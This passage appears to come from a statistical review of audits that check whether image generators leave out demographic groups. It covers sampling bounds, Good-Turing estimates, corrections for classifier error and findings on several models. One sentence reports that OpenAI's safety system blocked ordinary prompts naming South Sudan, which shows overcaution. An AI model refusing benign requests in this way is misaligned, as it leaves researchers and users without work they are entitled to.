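An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about prompts beyond those in the audit is also working with a limited sample of prompts, not just of images. Even a thousand images of one occupation reveal very little about another. Yin and colleagues test 48 objects, each in several sentence templates and with many seeds. To estimate uncertainty, they resample whole objects, so extra seeds for "car" don't count as extra objects.

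Survey statisticians express the cost of such clustering as an *effective sample size*, the number of independent images that would carry the same amount of information:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of images in each cluster, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the images in a cluster are. The correlation is 0 if they are no more alike than images from different clusters and 1 if every image in a cluster shows the same group.

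Commercial products can create clusters without users' knowledge. For example, a product might return four images per request and rewrite the prompt once for all four. If the new wording mentions a young white man, the whole batch will show young white men. If ρ is 0.5, a hundred images in 25 batches have an effective size of 100 / 2.5, or 40, and the bound after a zero rises from 3% to about 7%. Another product might instead ask for four visibly different people in each batch. ρ is then negative, and a complete absence is stronger evidence than it would be in the same number of independent images.

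Outsiders seldom know ρ, and the formula is only an approximation when the count is zero. Counting batches instead of images avoids both problems. If none of the 25 batches contains a member of the group, the share of batches with at least one member is below 11%, and the group's share of the images can't be higher than that. This bound is loose, but it holds however the images within a batch depend on each other. Requesting one image at a time, each in a new conversation, is better. Prompt rewriting then causes no problem, because every request gets its own wording and its own noise, so each image is an independent draw from the product as a whole. The product must also stay the same throughout, because a sample that spans an update describes a mixture of two systems.

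### Groups that nobody listed

Sometimes an auditor wants to know how much of a model's output belongs to groups that don't appear in the sample. Painsky traces the question to Laplace, who asked in the eighteenth century how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has always risen so far. Laplace added one to every count, which gives each unseen group an estimated rate of 1 / (n + k) for n images and k possible groups.

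The estimate is reasonable when the auditor lists only a few groups, but it becomes absurd when the list is long. Suppose fifty portraits of Brazilians all show white people, and the auditor's list has white Brazilians plus 300 Indigenous peoples. The estimate gives each Indigenous people a probability of 1/351, or 85% for all 300 combined. It therefore predicts that most of the next pictures will show Indigenous people, even though none of the first fifty did.

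Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a better method while working on the German Enigma cipher. They used the number of groups that appear exactly once to estimate how often unseen groups will appear. Say an auditor generates 300 pictures of "a family celebrating a religious festival" and sorts them by festival. If nine festivals appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is that 9/300, or 3%, of further pictures will show a festival not yet seen.

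The estimate covers all the unseen festivals together, and as Colombi and colleagues note, totals of this kind can't distinguish one fairly common missing category from many very rare ones. A festival that the model never draws adds nothing to the total. If every festival in the sample appeared dozens of times, the estimate would be zero. The auditor would then probably have seen nearly everything the model draws for this prompt, but most of the world's festivals might still be missing. Even without listing the missing festivals, the auditor would have good evidence that they are rare in the model's output.

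### Can the model draw them at all?

The bound 3/n shrinks as the sample grows but never reaches zero, so no number of images can prove that a model is unable to produce a group. *Missing data as data* makes a related point about crime reports. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglary, that is stronger evidence that none occurred than if 10% do, because few people remain who could have had one. This reasoning depends on the city having a fixed number of residents, whereas an image generator can always make another picture, so an auditor never gets close to having seen them all.

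Proof in the other direction takes only one picture, such as a Black woman doctor found by searching for the right starting noise.

Naming the group in the prompt gives the model a much easier test. If "a person from Australia" gives no Indigenous faces in a hundred images and "an Indigenous Australian" gives them nearly every time, the model can draw the group and the gap lies in its defaults. If the explicit prompt fails fifty times out of fifty, the auditor still hasn't proved that the model is unable to draw the group, but can say with 95% confidence that its success rate on that request is below 5.8%. For someone who needs such a picture, the difference hardly matters. To check their classifier, Wei and colleagues generated a hundred images for each combination of gender, race and age, naming the combination in the prompt. The classifier recognised people over sixty comparatively well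 in those images, which suggests that the models can draw older people when asked, although they seldom do so for "a person".

A generator that can draw a group may still draw it with little variety, which can be estimated from a sample. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, based their estimate on the birthday paradox, which says that among 23 people there is a better-than-even chance that two share a birthday. If a generator can make N equally likely pictures, a sample of about √N will probably contain a duplicate. Duplicates in samples of size s therefore suggest that the generator can make about s² different pictures.

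They tested generative adversarial networks, or GANs, an older kind of image generator trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Software picked out the twenty most similar pairs in each batch, and the researchers checked those pairs for near-duplicates. Two GANs trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities produced a near-duplicate in at least half of batches of about 400 faces, which suggests that each could generate fewer than 160,000 distinct faces. A third reached that rate only in batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million distinct faces.

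Arora and Zhang admit that a model that produced the same picture 10% of the time would fail the test within twenty images, even if the rest of its output was varied. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) adds that exact duplicates can't occur when images vary continuously, so the result depends on how similar two images must be to count as duplicates. A total of 160,000 faces also doesn't show which groups those faces represent.

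The test is more useful when it compares one category with another. Arora and Zhang ran it separately for each category in a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Batches of 50 were enough to find duplicate cars and frogs, while aeroplanes and birds took batches of 500, which suggests a hundred times as many distinct images. An auditor could do the same with prompts that name different groups of people. If near-identical faces turned up after fifty images for one group and only after five hundred for another, the model would have far fewer distinct faces for the first group, even if it drew that group every time someone asked.

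## How do labelling errors distort counts of rare groups?

The bounds for a sample with no members of a group assume that every image is labelled correctly, but classifiers miss some members of the group and mistake other people for members.

Two rates describe labelling errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of a group's true members who get the group's label. *Specificity* is the share of everyone else who don't get it, and the *false-positive rate* is 1 minus specificity. The terms come from medical testing, where a patient either has the disease or doesn't. For generated faces, a "true member" is a face that the auditor's chosen judges would recognise as belonging to the group.

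### False members and missed members

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 portraits and none shows anyone from a certain group. A classifier with a specificity of 99% will still wrongly assign about ten of them to the group. The auditor reports a rate of 1%, and nobody notices that the group is absent.

Now suppose that ten of the portraits do show members, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 70%, so it misses about three of them. If it makes no false positives, the auditor counts about seven, and the group looks rarer than it is.

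Real classifiers both miss members of the group and mislabel other faces as members. If a model draws the group 1% of the time, ten of 1,000 faces are members. The classifier labels about seven of them correctly and mislabels about ten of the other 990, so the count is about 17 and most of those labels are wrong. If the model never drew the group, the count would still be about ten. Chance moves either count by three or four.

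A false-positive rate of 1% is realistic. On the test set in *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), FairFace labelled race correctly 92.8% of the time, and DeepFace, another common classifier, did so 88.4% of the time. If a classifier with seven labels gets 7% of faces wrong and its errors are spread evenly across the other six labels, each label is wrongly applied to about 1.2% of the faces that don't belong to it.

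In the audit by Wei and colleagues, FairFace labelled three of the 1,000 neutral portraits from the generator Kolors as Black. A false-positive rate of 0.3% would be enough to produce all three.

An observed zero contains no false positives, but the classifier may have missed someone. Wei and colleagues are therefore only partly right that their zeros reflect complete absence and not measurement noise. With a sensitivity of 70%, the upper bound on the group's share after a zero in 1,000 images rises from 0.3% to 0.43%.

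Teo and Cheung (2021), in *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, studied how classifier errors affect measured bias, using simulated generators that sampled real photographs in known proportions. As the classifier got worse, a completely one-sided generator looked less biased and a perfectly even one looked more biased, which they call the "pinching effect". An uncorrected count therefore understates a generator's bias most when a group is completely absent.

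### The standard correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen gave the usual solution in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The observed rate is the sum of the members who get the label and the non-members who get it by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

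Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the 17 faces in 1,000, the formula gives (0.017 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.007 / 0.69, or about 1%, which matches the true count of ten members.

It works this well because both error rates were given. The table shows what happens when the auditor is slightly wrong about the false-positive rate, with sensitivity still at 70%.

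| Faces with the label, in 1,000 | Estimate if the false-positive rate is 0.5% | If it is 1% | If it is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | −0.7% | −1.5% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0% | −0.7% |
| 17 | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 200 | 28.1% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

The choice hardly matters for the group with 200 faces, but it determines whether the model draws the group with ten faces at all.

Several of these estimates are negative, which is impossible for a real rate. An estimate is negative whenever the observed rate is below the assumed false-positive rate. This can happen even if the auditor has the right error rates. When the group is absent and the false-positive rate is 1%, about 46% of samples of 1,000 will by chance contain fewer than ten false positives and so give a negative estimate. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, identify two main problems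 with the method: it often gives negative estimates, and its usual confidence intervals treat the error rates as exactly known.

Some papers, such as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, replace negative values with zero. This is a bad practice in an audit of missing groups, because "0%" then looks like a finding of complete absence. Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, prints "<0" instead, so the auditor can ask whether the result came from chance or from an error rate that doesn't fit these images.

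In an example from *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), 225 pregnant women and girls in East Africa took a rapid HIV test, and 12 of them, or 5.3%, tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the test's specificity, which the researchers had to estimate from just 32 people without HIV, so testing more people in the main survey would have helped very little.

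### CLEAM

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) applied this kind of correction to image generators. Its method, CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement), handles attributes with two values, such as male and female.

The calculation begins with the classifier's accuracy for each sex, measured on labelled photographs. Every generated face then falls into one of four categories: a woman labelled as a woman, a woman labelled as a man, a man labelled as a man, or a man labelled as a woman. The probability of each category is the true share of that sex multiplied by the chance that the classifier gives that label to a face of that sex. The four counts follow a multinomial distribution, which is like the distribution of heads in coin tosses but allows more than two outcomes. In a large sample, the share of faces labelled female roughly follows a normal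 distribution, or bell curve, centred on the observed rate in Rogan and Gladen's first equation.

The researchers classify 30 batches of 400 images and average the share of women across the batches. For the *point estimate*, they apply a formula identical to Rogan and Gladen's to that average. For the *interval estimate*, they use the variation between batches to calculate an ordinary 95% confidence interval around the average, then apply the same formula to both ends.

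To test it, they needed to know the right answer. They paid online workers to label about 9,000 faces from StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on celebrity photographs, with four workers looking at each face. By this count, 64.2% were women. A classifier that recognised 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men put the share at 61.0%. CLEAM corrects it:

(0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 + 0.983 − 1) = 0.638

CLEAM reduced the relative error from 4.98% to 0.62%, or from 3.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Its interval, from 62.9% to 64.6%, includes the hand count, while the uncorrected one doesn't. Earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of 0.32% to 2.35%, all smaller than the error in the uncorrected measurement.

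In the same test on Stable Diffusion, false positives inflated a minority's measured share. For the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", 18.6% of the faces were women by hand count. The classifier wrongly labelled about 2.5% of men as women, which raised the measured share to 20.3%, and CLEAM corrected it to 18.7%.

These results are convincing for groups of this size. They are harder to apply to missing groups, because the supplement lists the assumption "Generators are not completely biased." The reasoning is that a generator trained on a reliable dataset containing every class will learn some representation of each. But an auditor of a missing group is trying to find out whether the model has learned to produce that group. The assumption is needed because the bell curve is a poor approximation when a true share is at or near zero. In the controlled tests, the smaller group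 never made up less than 10% of the faces.

The formula still produces an estimate when a group is absent. With 12,000 images, the bell curve may be a tolerable approximation, because there are plenty of false positives to count. The bigger problem is that CLEAM's interval treats the classifier's accuracy as exact. Suppose none of the 12,000 images shows the group, sensitivity is 70%, and the false-positive rate is 1%, but the validation photographs had suggested 0.8%. The estimate is then about 0.29%, with a 95% interval from 0.03% to 0.55%. Because the interval excludes zero, an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model sometimes depicts the group.

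Edwards and colleagues describe how to remedy this by resampling the validation data along with the main data, so that uncertainty about the error rates widens the interval. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* compares other ways to include this uncertainty.

Recent audits of image generators don't make even CLEAM's correction for classifier error. *BiasIG* (2026) calculates each group's share directly from its classifier's labels. It also discards an image if the classifier keeps returning "unknown", which could remove faces that fit none of its categories. Wei and colleagues report uncorrected counts too. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) argues that classifier error is unlikely to explain the gender gap it found, because its classifier labelled 76.4% of faces male and only an implausibly large error could produce that from an even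 split. This is a good argument about a gap of 26 percentage points, but it doesn't help with a group whose whole share is 1%.

### Error rates from real photographs

Correcting a count for labelling errors requires error rates that apply to the images in the audit. Most classifiers were trained on photographs, and generated images can differ from photographs in ways that cause labelling errors. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) used a classifier to find 29,073 people in images from the sharing site CivitAI. It warns that many such images mix cartoonish and photorealistic features, and that this may have distorted its counts.

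Teo and colleagues checked whether the error rates they measured on real photographs held for generated images, and concluded that they did. But for StyleSwin, a second GAN trained on the same celebrity photographs, the classifier recognised 98.3% of real men and 96.6% of generated ones, so it mistook men for women twice as often in generated images (3.4% against 1.7%). If a generator produced only men, a correction based on the real photographs would still put the share of women at 1.8%. This was a favourable case, since the generator and the classifier had learned from the same kind of picture.

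Specificity can also change simply because the mix of non-members changes. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 10% of Latino faces as Indian but makes this mistake with no other group. In a validation set where Latino faces are a fifth of the non-Indian faces, the false-positive rate is 2%. For a generator that draws no Latino people, the rate is zero, and for one that draws almost only Latino people, it is close to 10%. Teo and colleagues sketch a version of CLEAM for more than two labels that would account for this, but it requires estimating a separate error rate for each way one label can be mistaken for another, which means 42 rates for FairFace's seven races.

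### Error rates from explicit prompts

An auditor can instead validate the classifier on generated faces, using the group named in the prompt as the correct label. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) did this with 1,832 faces from two generators and describes the faces' demographics as "known for certain". FairFace's race label matched the prompt about 95% of the time.

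The researchers knew for certain only what they had asked the generator to draw. It may have drawn someone else or exaggerated the features that make a group easy to label, as in the faces that Wei and colleagues showed their raters. The study also found that three classifiers agreed closely with each other, but they may have agreed because the faces were easy to label.

This kind of validation is partly circular, and it is least reliable for the groups that generators draw worst. Jess Smith's prompts asked ChatGPT to show her with a shortened left arm. A classifier that correctly found no shortened arm in the failed portraits would score a sensitivity of zero, because the validation treats what the prompt asked for as the correct label.

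Wei and colleagues' results suggest that error rates from explicit prompts don't apply to open ones. When their prompts named a race and an emotion, FairFace labelled 70% of the White faces in happy portraits as White, and 80% of those in disgusted ones. For the open prompt with no emotion, it labelled more than 80% of the faces from three of the models as White. Applying the correction to an observed share of 90%, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, gives an impossible White share of 113%. The sensitivities were averages over eight models, so they may be wrong for these three.

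### Asking members to check

An auditor can avoid relying on borrowed error rates by having members of the group check the audit's own images. They should see every face that the classifier labelled as a member and a random sample of the rest. Walter points out in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* that medical researchers usually check only the positives, although estimating both error rates normally requires checking negatives too. In an audit, checking only the positives would remove faces wrongly labelled as members but leave out the members that the classifier missed.

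In the example with 17 candidates among 1,000 portraits, members might confirm seven. They would also check 300 of the other 983 faces, mixed in with the candidates so that nobody knows which ones the classifier picked. If they recognise one more person among the 300, there are probably about three among the 983, which makes about ten in all. If they recognise nobody among the 300, the 95% upper bound on the group's share of the 983 is 1%, or about ten faces, so the total lies between seven and 17.

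If the classifier flags every face with even a slight chance of belonging to the group, the members have more candidates to check, but fewer people from the group are left among the unflagged faces. If the classifier has no label for the group, as FairFace has none for Indigenous peoples, it flags no candidates, and the members can find people from the group only in the random selection.

For a single prompt, members may not need the classifier. At the speed of Wei and colleagues' raters, one person could look through 1,000 portraits in 50 minutes and all 56,000 faces in that audit in about 47 hours.

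## What have audits found about missing groups?

Wei and colleagues tested eight image generators that anyone can download, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. They gave each model seven prompts. One asked for a portrait of a person, and the others for a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful person. They kept 1,000 faces for each prompt on each model, or 56,000 in all.

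They then sorted the faces from the neutral prompt into 24 intersectional cells, which combine two genders, four racial groups and three age bands (under 40, 40 to 59, and 60 or over). On average, 16.5 of the 24 cells held fewer than ten faces in a thousand. FLUX had the fewest such cells, with 11, while Proteus and SANA had 20 each.

Even a generator that matched the population exactly would show a few groups in less than 1% of its faces. By a rough calculation from population figures, older Black men and older Black women would each make up about 0.4%. Middle-aged Black men and middle-aged Black women would each be just above 1%, so in a sample of 1,000 they would sometimes fall below it. That makes two to four groups below 1%, and the models have far more.

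Most of the gap comes from age. FairFace, the classifier in this audit, classified only 41 of the 8,000 neutral faces as 60 or over, although roughly one person in seven worldwide is that old. According to the paper's cell counts, 19 of the 41 were white men and only eight were women, seven of them from Kolors. None of the eight models produced an older Black woman. A proportionate generator would produce about four per thousand faces, and about 1.5% of samples of that size would include none. Chance might explain this result for one model, but it can't explain it for all eight.

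The paper's conflicting statements about its random seed don't undermine these counts, because the faces within each set vary. But if the same series of seeds was used for all seven prompts, the sets for different emotions are not fully independent.

### Young Black women

Young Black women make up 1.3% of the neutral portraits on average, against a world baseline of 5.27%. Wei and colleagues calculate this baseline by multiplying the shares of the world's people who are under 40 (62.7%), female (49.7%) and Black (16.9%), which assumes the three traits are unrelated. But more than four-fifths of people in sub-Saharan Africa are under 40, so the true baseline is nearer 7% and the shortfall is somewhat larger than the paper reports.

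Four models clearly under-represent young Black women, as they drew none. If portraits matched the world baseline, a thousand would include about 53 young Black women, and the chance of seeing none would be far below one in a billion. Discarded images can't explain the gap either. Wei and colleagues replaced pictures in which software found no face, but for the neutral prompt this affected at most 1.8% of any model's images.

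Testing whether the models avoid young Black women in particular requires a separate comparison with each model's independence baseline. This is the rate at which young Black women would appear if age, gender and race were unrelated in the model's images, given its separate rates for young people, women and Black people. The table converts the paper's baselines into expected counts. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the chance of seeing as few young Black women as the model showed, or fewer, if the baseline were the true rate.

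| Model | Black faces in 1,000 | Young Black women expected | Young Black women seen | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA | 0 | 0 | 0 | Certain |
| Proteus | 9 | 0.2 | 0 | 78% |
| Hunyuan | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 46% |
| Kolors | 3 | 1.3 | 0 | 28% |
| Qwen | 201 | 21 | 17 | 23% |
| FLUX | 88 | 25 | 19 | 14% |
| Wan2.1 | 200 | 93 | 64 | Under 0.1% |
| SD3 | 139 | 23 | 6 | Under 0.01% |

Wei and colleagues point out that these models rarely draw Black people at all, so the four zeros are not evidence that the models suppress young Black women in particular.

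They also write that FLUX, SD3 and Qwen produce fewer young Black women than you would expect from each model's separate rates of young women and Black faces. Only SD3's gap is clearly larger than sampling variation would explain. Young women make up about 17% of all SD3's faces but only 4% of its Black faces. FLUX and Qwen also show gaps in this direction, but chance would often produce gaps of that size. If the rates held, about 10,000 images from each model would be enough to tell whether the gaps are real.

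Wan2.1 shows the second-clearest sign of suppression in the table. Young women are about 46% of its faces overall but 32% of its Black faces. The paper treats Wan2.1 as the exception because its 6.4% is above the world baseline, but the figure is that high because the model draws so many Black people.

Wei and colleagues had 192 chances to find an odd gap, with 24 cells for each of eight models. Correcting for this lowers the significance threshold from 5% to about 0.03%. SD3's gap remains clearly significant, and Wan2.1's is borderline. Labelling errors probably don't explain SD3's gap, since about a hundred of its 139 faces labelled "Black" would have to belong to other groups.

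Whether the Chinese models underrepresent a group depends more on which population they are compared with. Hunyuan's portraits are about 90% Asian, and one Black face in a thousand is far below the Black share of the world's population but not below the Black share of China's.

All eight models can draw Black people when asked, including SANA, which drew none in a thousand open prompts. In the test with 19 human raters, each model supplied an equal share of the faces, and the raters recognised 97% of the Black ones. If even one model had been unable to draw Black people, that figure could not have been much above 88%.

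### What one extra word does

Which groups are missing also depends on the wording of the prompt. Across the eight models, Black people make up 8% of the neutral portraits, 19% of the happy ones and 1.4% of the disgusted ones. An auditor who asked only for "a happy person" would conclude that these models slightly over-represent Black people compared with the world population.

Women make up 42% of the neutral faces but under 5% of the angry ones. The FairFace classifier labelled 41 of the 8,000 neutral faces as 60 or over, compared with 442 of the 8,000 angry faces and none of the 8,000 surprised ones. With samples this large, chance can't explain these differences. Labelling errors can't explain the gender gap either, because FairFace correctly identified at least 97% of women whatever the emotion.

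The language of the prompt had an even larger effect on Kolors. With an English prompt, 46.2% of the faces it generated were women's. When Wei and colleagues translated the prompt into Chinese, using words that don't indicate gender, the figure fell to 0.3%. The other three Chinese models had no comparable drop. An audit using only English prompts would have rated Kolors one of the two most gender-balanced models.

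### Surnames, cities and jobs

Mucher and colleagues wanted an audit that American schools and other public bodies could use when buying products. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, they argue that a racial target would be legally risky for such a buyer. In 2023 the US Supreme Court called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", and forcing a company to meet demographic targets could count as compelling its speech.

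American discrimination law has long used indirect evidence. A lender that refuses mortgages in certain neighbourhoods, or an employer that rejects applicants with certain names, may be discriminating by race even if its rules never mention race. Lawyers call these stand-ins for race proxies, and Mucher and colleagues use them to audit image generators. Their 150 prompts cover fifty places, fifty occupations and fifty surnames, and none mentions race. Each has a census figure to compare with the pictures. They argue that measuring a model this way discloses facts about it without dictating what it should show, though no court has ruled on an audit like theirs.

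The researchers generated 100 images per prompt with Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell, or 15,000 per model. All three tended to show fewer Black people than expected from census shares. Google's Imagen 4 Fast showed the fewest. Gemini, which was used as the classifier, labelled 172 of Imagen's 15,000 faces Black, or 1.1%. If the average census share across the prompts were only 5%, matching it would have required 750. The real average is probably higher, because the researchers deliberately included the places, jobs and surnames where each racial group is most common.

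Imagen never reached the census figure for any prompt where that figure was above 5%. A generator that matched the census exactly would fall short on a single prompt in nearly half of its samples of 100, but it would fall short on twenty such prompts in a row less than once in a million attempts. The widest gaps were for surnames and places where more than 40% of people are Black, which makes chance an even less likely explanation.

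Imagen's result also holds up when the labels are checked against a separate measurement of skin colour. The researchers scored lightness from 0 to 100, and across the three models, most faces that scored below 40 were ones Gemini had labelled Black. Only 40 of Imagen's images scored that low. Lighting affects such measurements, but the two methods agree here even though they are prone to different errors.

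The findings about Hispanic people are much weaker. Stable Diffusion appeared to show too few of them, and Imagen appeared to show too many in its pictures of people from particular places. But the raters' labels for who looked Hispanic matched Gemini's so poorly that either result could come from the labels rather than the images.

All three models came close to census figures for the surnames Schmidt, Chen and Kim, and reasonably close for software developers. They did worse with surnames that point less clearly to a national origin. For example, "Charles" is a common surname among Black Americans, but the models showed too few Black people when prompted with it.

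### Google's and OpenAI's default person

Roberto Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested two commercial models in January 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He asked each model for "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", making each request 400 times. The classifier DeepFace labelled about 96% of the faces White.

| Label | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, of 1,600 | GPT Image 1.5, of 1,600 |
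|---|---|---|
| White | 1,535 | 1,550 |
| Latino or Hispanic | 42 | 6 |
| Middle Eastern | 23 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 38 |
| Asian | 0 | 6 |

Gemini's counts of zero for Black and Asian people depend on DeepFace's labels, which are not very accurate. In a comparison by Wei and colleagues, the labels matched the race named in the prompt for about three-quarters of generated faces. Still, if Gemini had drawn Black people at their 12% share of the US population, there would have been 192 of them, and DeepFace would have had to mislabel more than 98% of them to make a count of zero plausible. The calculation for Asian people is similar, so the two zeros are good evidence that Gemini under-represented both groups.

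GPT's zero for Middle Eastern people is not reliable evidence that the model showed none, because those faces are hard to classify and DeepFace may well have labeled some of them White.

The 38 GPT faces that DeepFace labelled Black are also doubtful. Balestri measured skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest), and none of GPT's faces reached type V. GPT may have generated light-skinned Black people, or DeepFace may have mislabelled people from other groups. Gemini did produce some type V faces, but DeepFace labelled none Black. Someone would have to look at the pictures to know what they show.

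Balestri's table has no row for Indian faces, though DeepFace can assign that label, and the table's five rows add up to all 3,200 faces. Unless he merged Indian with Asian, DeepFace labelled none of the faces from either model as Indian. Indians are more than a sixth of the world's population, and Balestri doesn't mention their absence.

By default, Gemini drew women 94% of the time and GPT drew men 71% of the time. GPT's results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. "A human being" produced three women in 400 pictures, while "someone" produced 290. Testing only the first phrase would have suggested that GPT almost never draws women.

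These figures describe two models in one month. Both companies have since released newer ones.

### Judges and surgeons

Pictures of professionals often come in small sets, so it is easy to read too much into who is missing. All twenty of the judges that Ferreira got from ChatGPT were white men. If a third of the judges ChatGPT draws were women, only about one set of twenty in 3,000 would contain no women, so their absence is strong evidence that ChatGPT draws women less often than that for those prompts. The absence of Black judges is weaker evidence, because even if 12% of the judges ChatGPT draws were Black, about 8% of sets of twenty would contain none.

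*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) reports that earlier audits found AI-generated surgeons and physicians were disproportionately white men compared with the real workforce. This is a claim of under-representation, not absence. Fewer than 6% of US doctors are Black, so a set of fifty generated surgeons with no Black person can't show that a model falls below that figure.

### When the prompt names the group

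The richest evidence from explicit prompts comes from people who tried to make image generators fail. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. More than 500 participants wrote prompts drawn from local life, looked at up to twelve pictures from several models, and submitted those they considered harmful. The resulting dataset contains 26,139 prompt-picture pairs.

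One participant in Ghana asked for "An Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery." The Ewe are a people of Ghana and Togo. The picture showed a white man operating on a sheep, and no Ewe person. The model had apparently treated "Ewe" as the English word for a female sheep.

Other pictures replaced something local with something more familiar to Western viewers. Pictures of Indian street food showed burgers and chips, and the Hindu goddess Saraswati held a guitar instead of a veena, the stringed instrument she traditionally plays. Pictures of a broad group could also leave out smaller groups within it. The prompt "a religious Indian" produced only Hindu imagery, although India has some 200 million Muslims.

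Rastogi and colleagues say the most common failure in the collection was that models could not render culturally significant things correctly. They based this on written comments, which accompanied only 15.3% of the submissions. They left Nigeria out of this analysis because its participants wrote almost no comments, and they used a language model to group the comments before reading them. When participants chose a type of harm from a fixed list, they most often chose stereotypes and bias.

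The collection can't show how often these failures happen. Participants looked for failures and submitted only those, so nobody knows how many acceptable pictures they left out. A single picture of a sheep shows that a model can misread "Ewe", but to find out how often it does, someone would have to send the same prompt many times and count the errors.

In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) used a fixed set of prompts to ask DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview for pictures of people from 206 countries cooking, jogging, playing soccer, drinking coffee and working on a laptop. Of the 2,060 pictures, 28.4% showed someone in traditional dress, sometimes in clothes unsuitable for sport. This was more common for the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa than for other regions. With only ten pictures per country,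 the study supports conclusions about regions but few about any one nationality.

Alsudais's study has no images for South Sudan, Sudan or Myanmar, which together have more than 100 million people. OpenAI's safety system rejected prompts containing "South Sudan", and Alsudais also could not generate images for the other two countries. Because the requests were blocked, the countries' absence doesn't show whether the image model could have produced the images.

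The newest models in these audits respond to prompts that name large groups, but they may depict some groups less flatteringly than others. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* used three automated measures of attractiveness to score faces from 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8. On all three measures, the faces from prompts for Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian people ranked in the bottom three.

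The measures may favour white faces, so the researchers also applied them to photographs of real people. On the main measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in photographs and 0.61 in generated images, so the generators widen the gap. However, the study groups faces by the words in the prompt, so an image generated from a prompt for a Nigerian would count as Nigerian even if it failed to show one. The study therefore measures how models portray the groups requested, but doesn't test how reliably they depict those groups at all.

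### Which findings hold up

The table shows whether the main findings from open prompts pass the same two checks. A finding fails the first check if sampling variation could easily have produced it, and the second if plausible labelling errors could have produced it.

| Finding | Survives the sampling check? | Survives the labelling check? |
|---|---|---|
| Eight downloadable models rarely draw people over 60 | Yes | Yes |
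| SANA, Proteus, Hunyuan and Kolors under-represent young Black women compared with the world | Yes | Yes |
| The same four models suppress that combination in particular | No | Not tested, since there are too few Black faces |
| SD3 draws fewer young Black women than its separate rates imply | Yes | Probably |
| Wan2.1 does the same | Borderline after correction | Probably |
| FLUX and Qwen do the same | No | Not needed |
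| Imagen 4 Fast under-represents Black Americans | Yes | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo under-represents Hispanic Americans | Probably | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image under-represents Black and Asian people | Yes | Yes |
| GPT Image 1.5 never draws Middle Eastern people | No, since a zero can't prove "never" | No |

The findings that pass both checks concern older people, Black people and, for one model, Asian people. Those groups are large, and classifiers recognise them fairly well. None of the three audits of open prompts counts Indigenous people separately, so we can't tell from their 104,200 images whether the Indigenous woman from Bangladesh would find anyone from her community.

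## Does absence harm the people who are missing?

An audit can show that a model rarely depicts a group, but not whether the group's members mind, because none of them take part in the audit. The most direct evidence about the people left out comes from the study in which an Indigenous woman from Bangladesh looked for her people in a hundred pictures and found none of them.

Ghosh and colleagues ran that study in two parts, both with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and fifty images per prompt. In the first, 133 crowdworkers arranged twenty of the images for "a person" in a diamond-shaped grid, from most to least like what they had expected. One face was the third most typical of the fifty, judged by its average similarity to the others, yet 39 people put it in the single cell at the bottom. The face people most often placed in the top two rows was only the fortieth most typical. The typical images were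 therefore a poor match for what people expected. But the crowdworkers could rank only faces the model had generated, so the exercise gives no information about missing groups.

In the second part, the researchers interviewed 14 users over Zoom for 45 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees chose two prompts that matched their own gender or nationality, ranked the images and discussed whether they saw themselves in them. Their answers show how people react when they are asked to find themselves in images and can't, but not whether the feeling lasts or whether they would have noticed the gap when making images for another purpose. Ghosh and colleagues write that such harms can affect physical and mental health, but they measured neither.

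### Two people who found nobody

The woman from Bangladesh and the man from an Indian city had similar experiences, probably for different reasons. About a third of Indians live in towns and cities. The paper doesn't name the woman's community, but in Bangladesh's 2022 census, Indigenous peoples together make up about 1% of the population, and the largest group, the Chakma, makes up about 0.3%. The table applies the zero-count formula, (1 − p)^n, to both cases.

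| Group, if the model drew it at its population share | Rate | Chance of none in 50 | Chance of none in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Indians, all recognisable | 33% | Under one in 100 million | Under one in 100 quadrillion |
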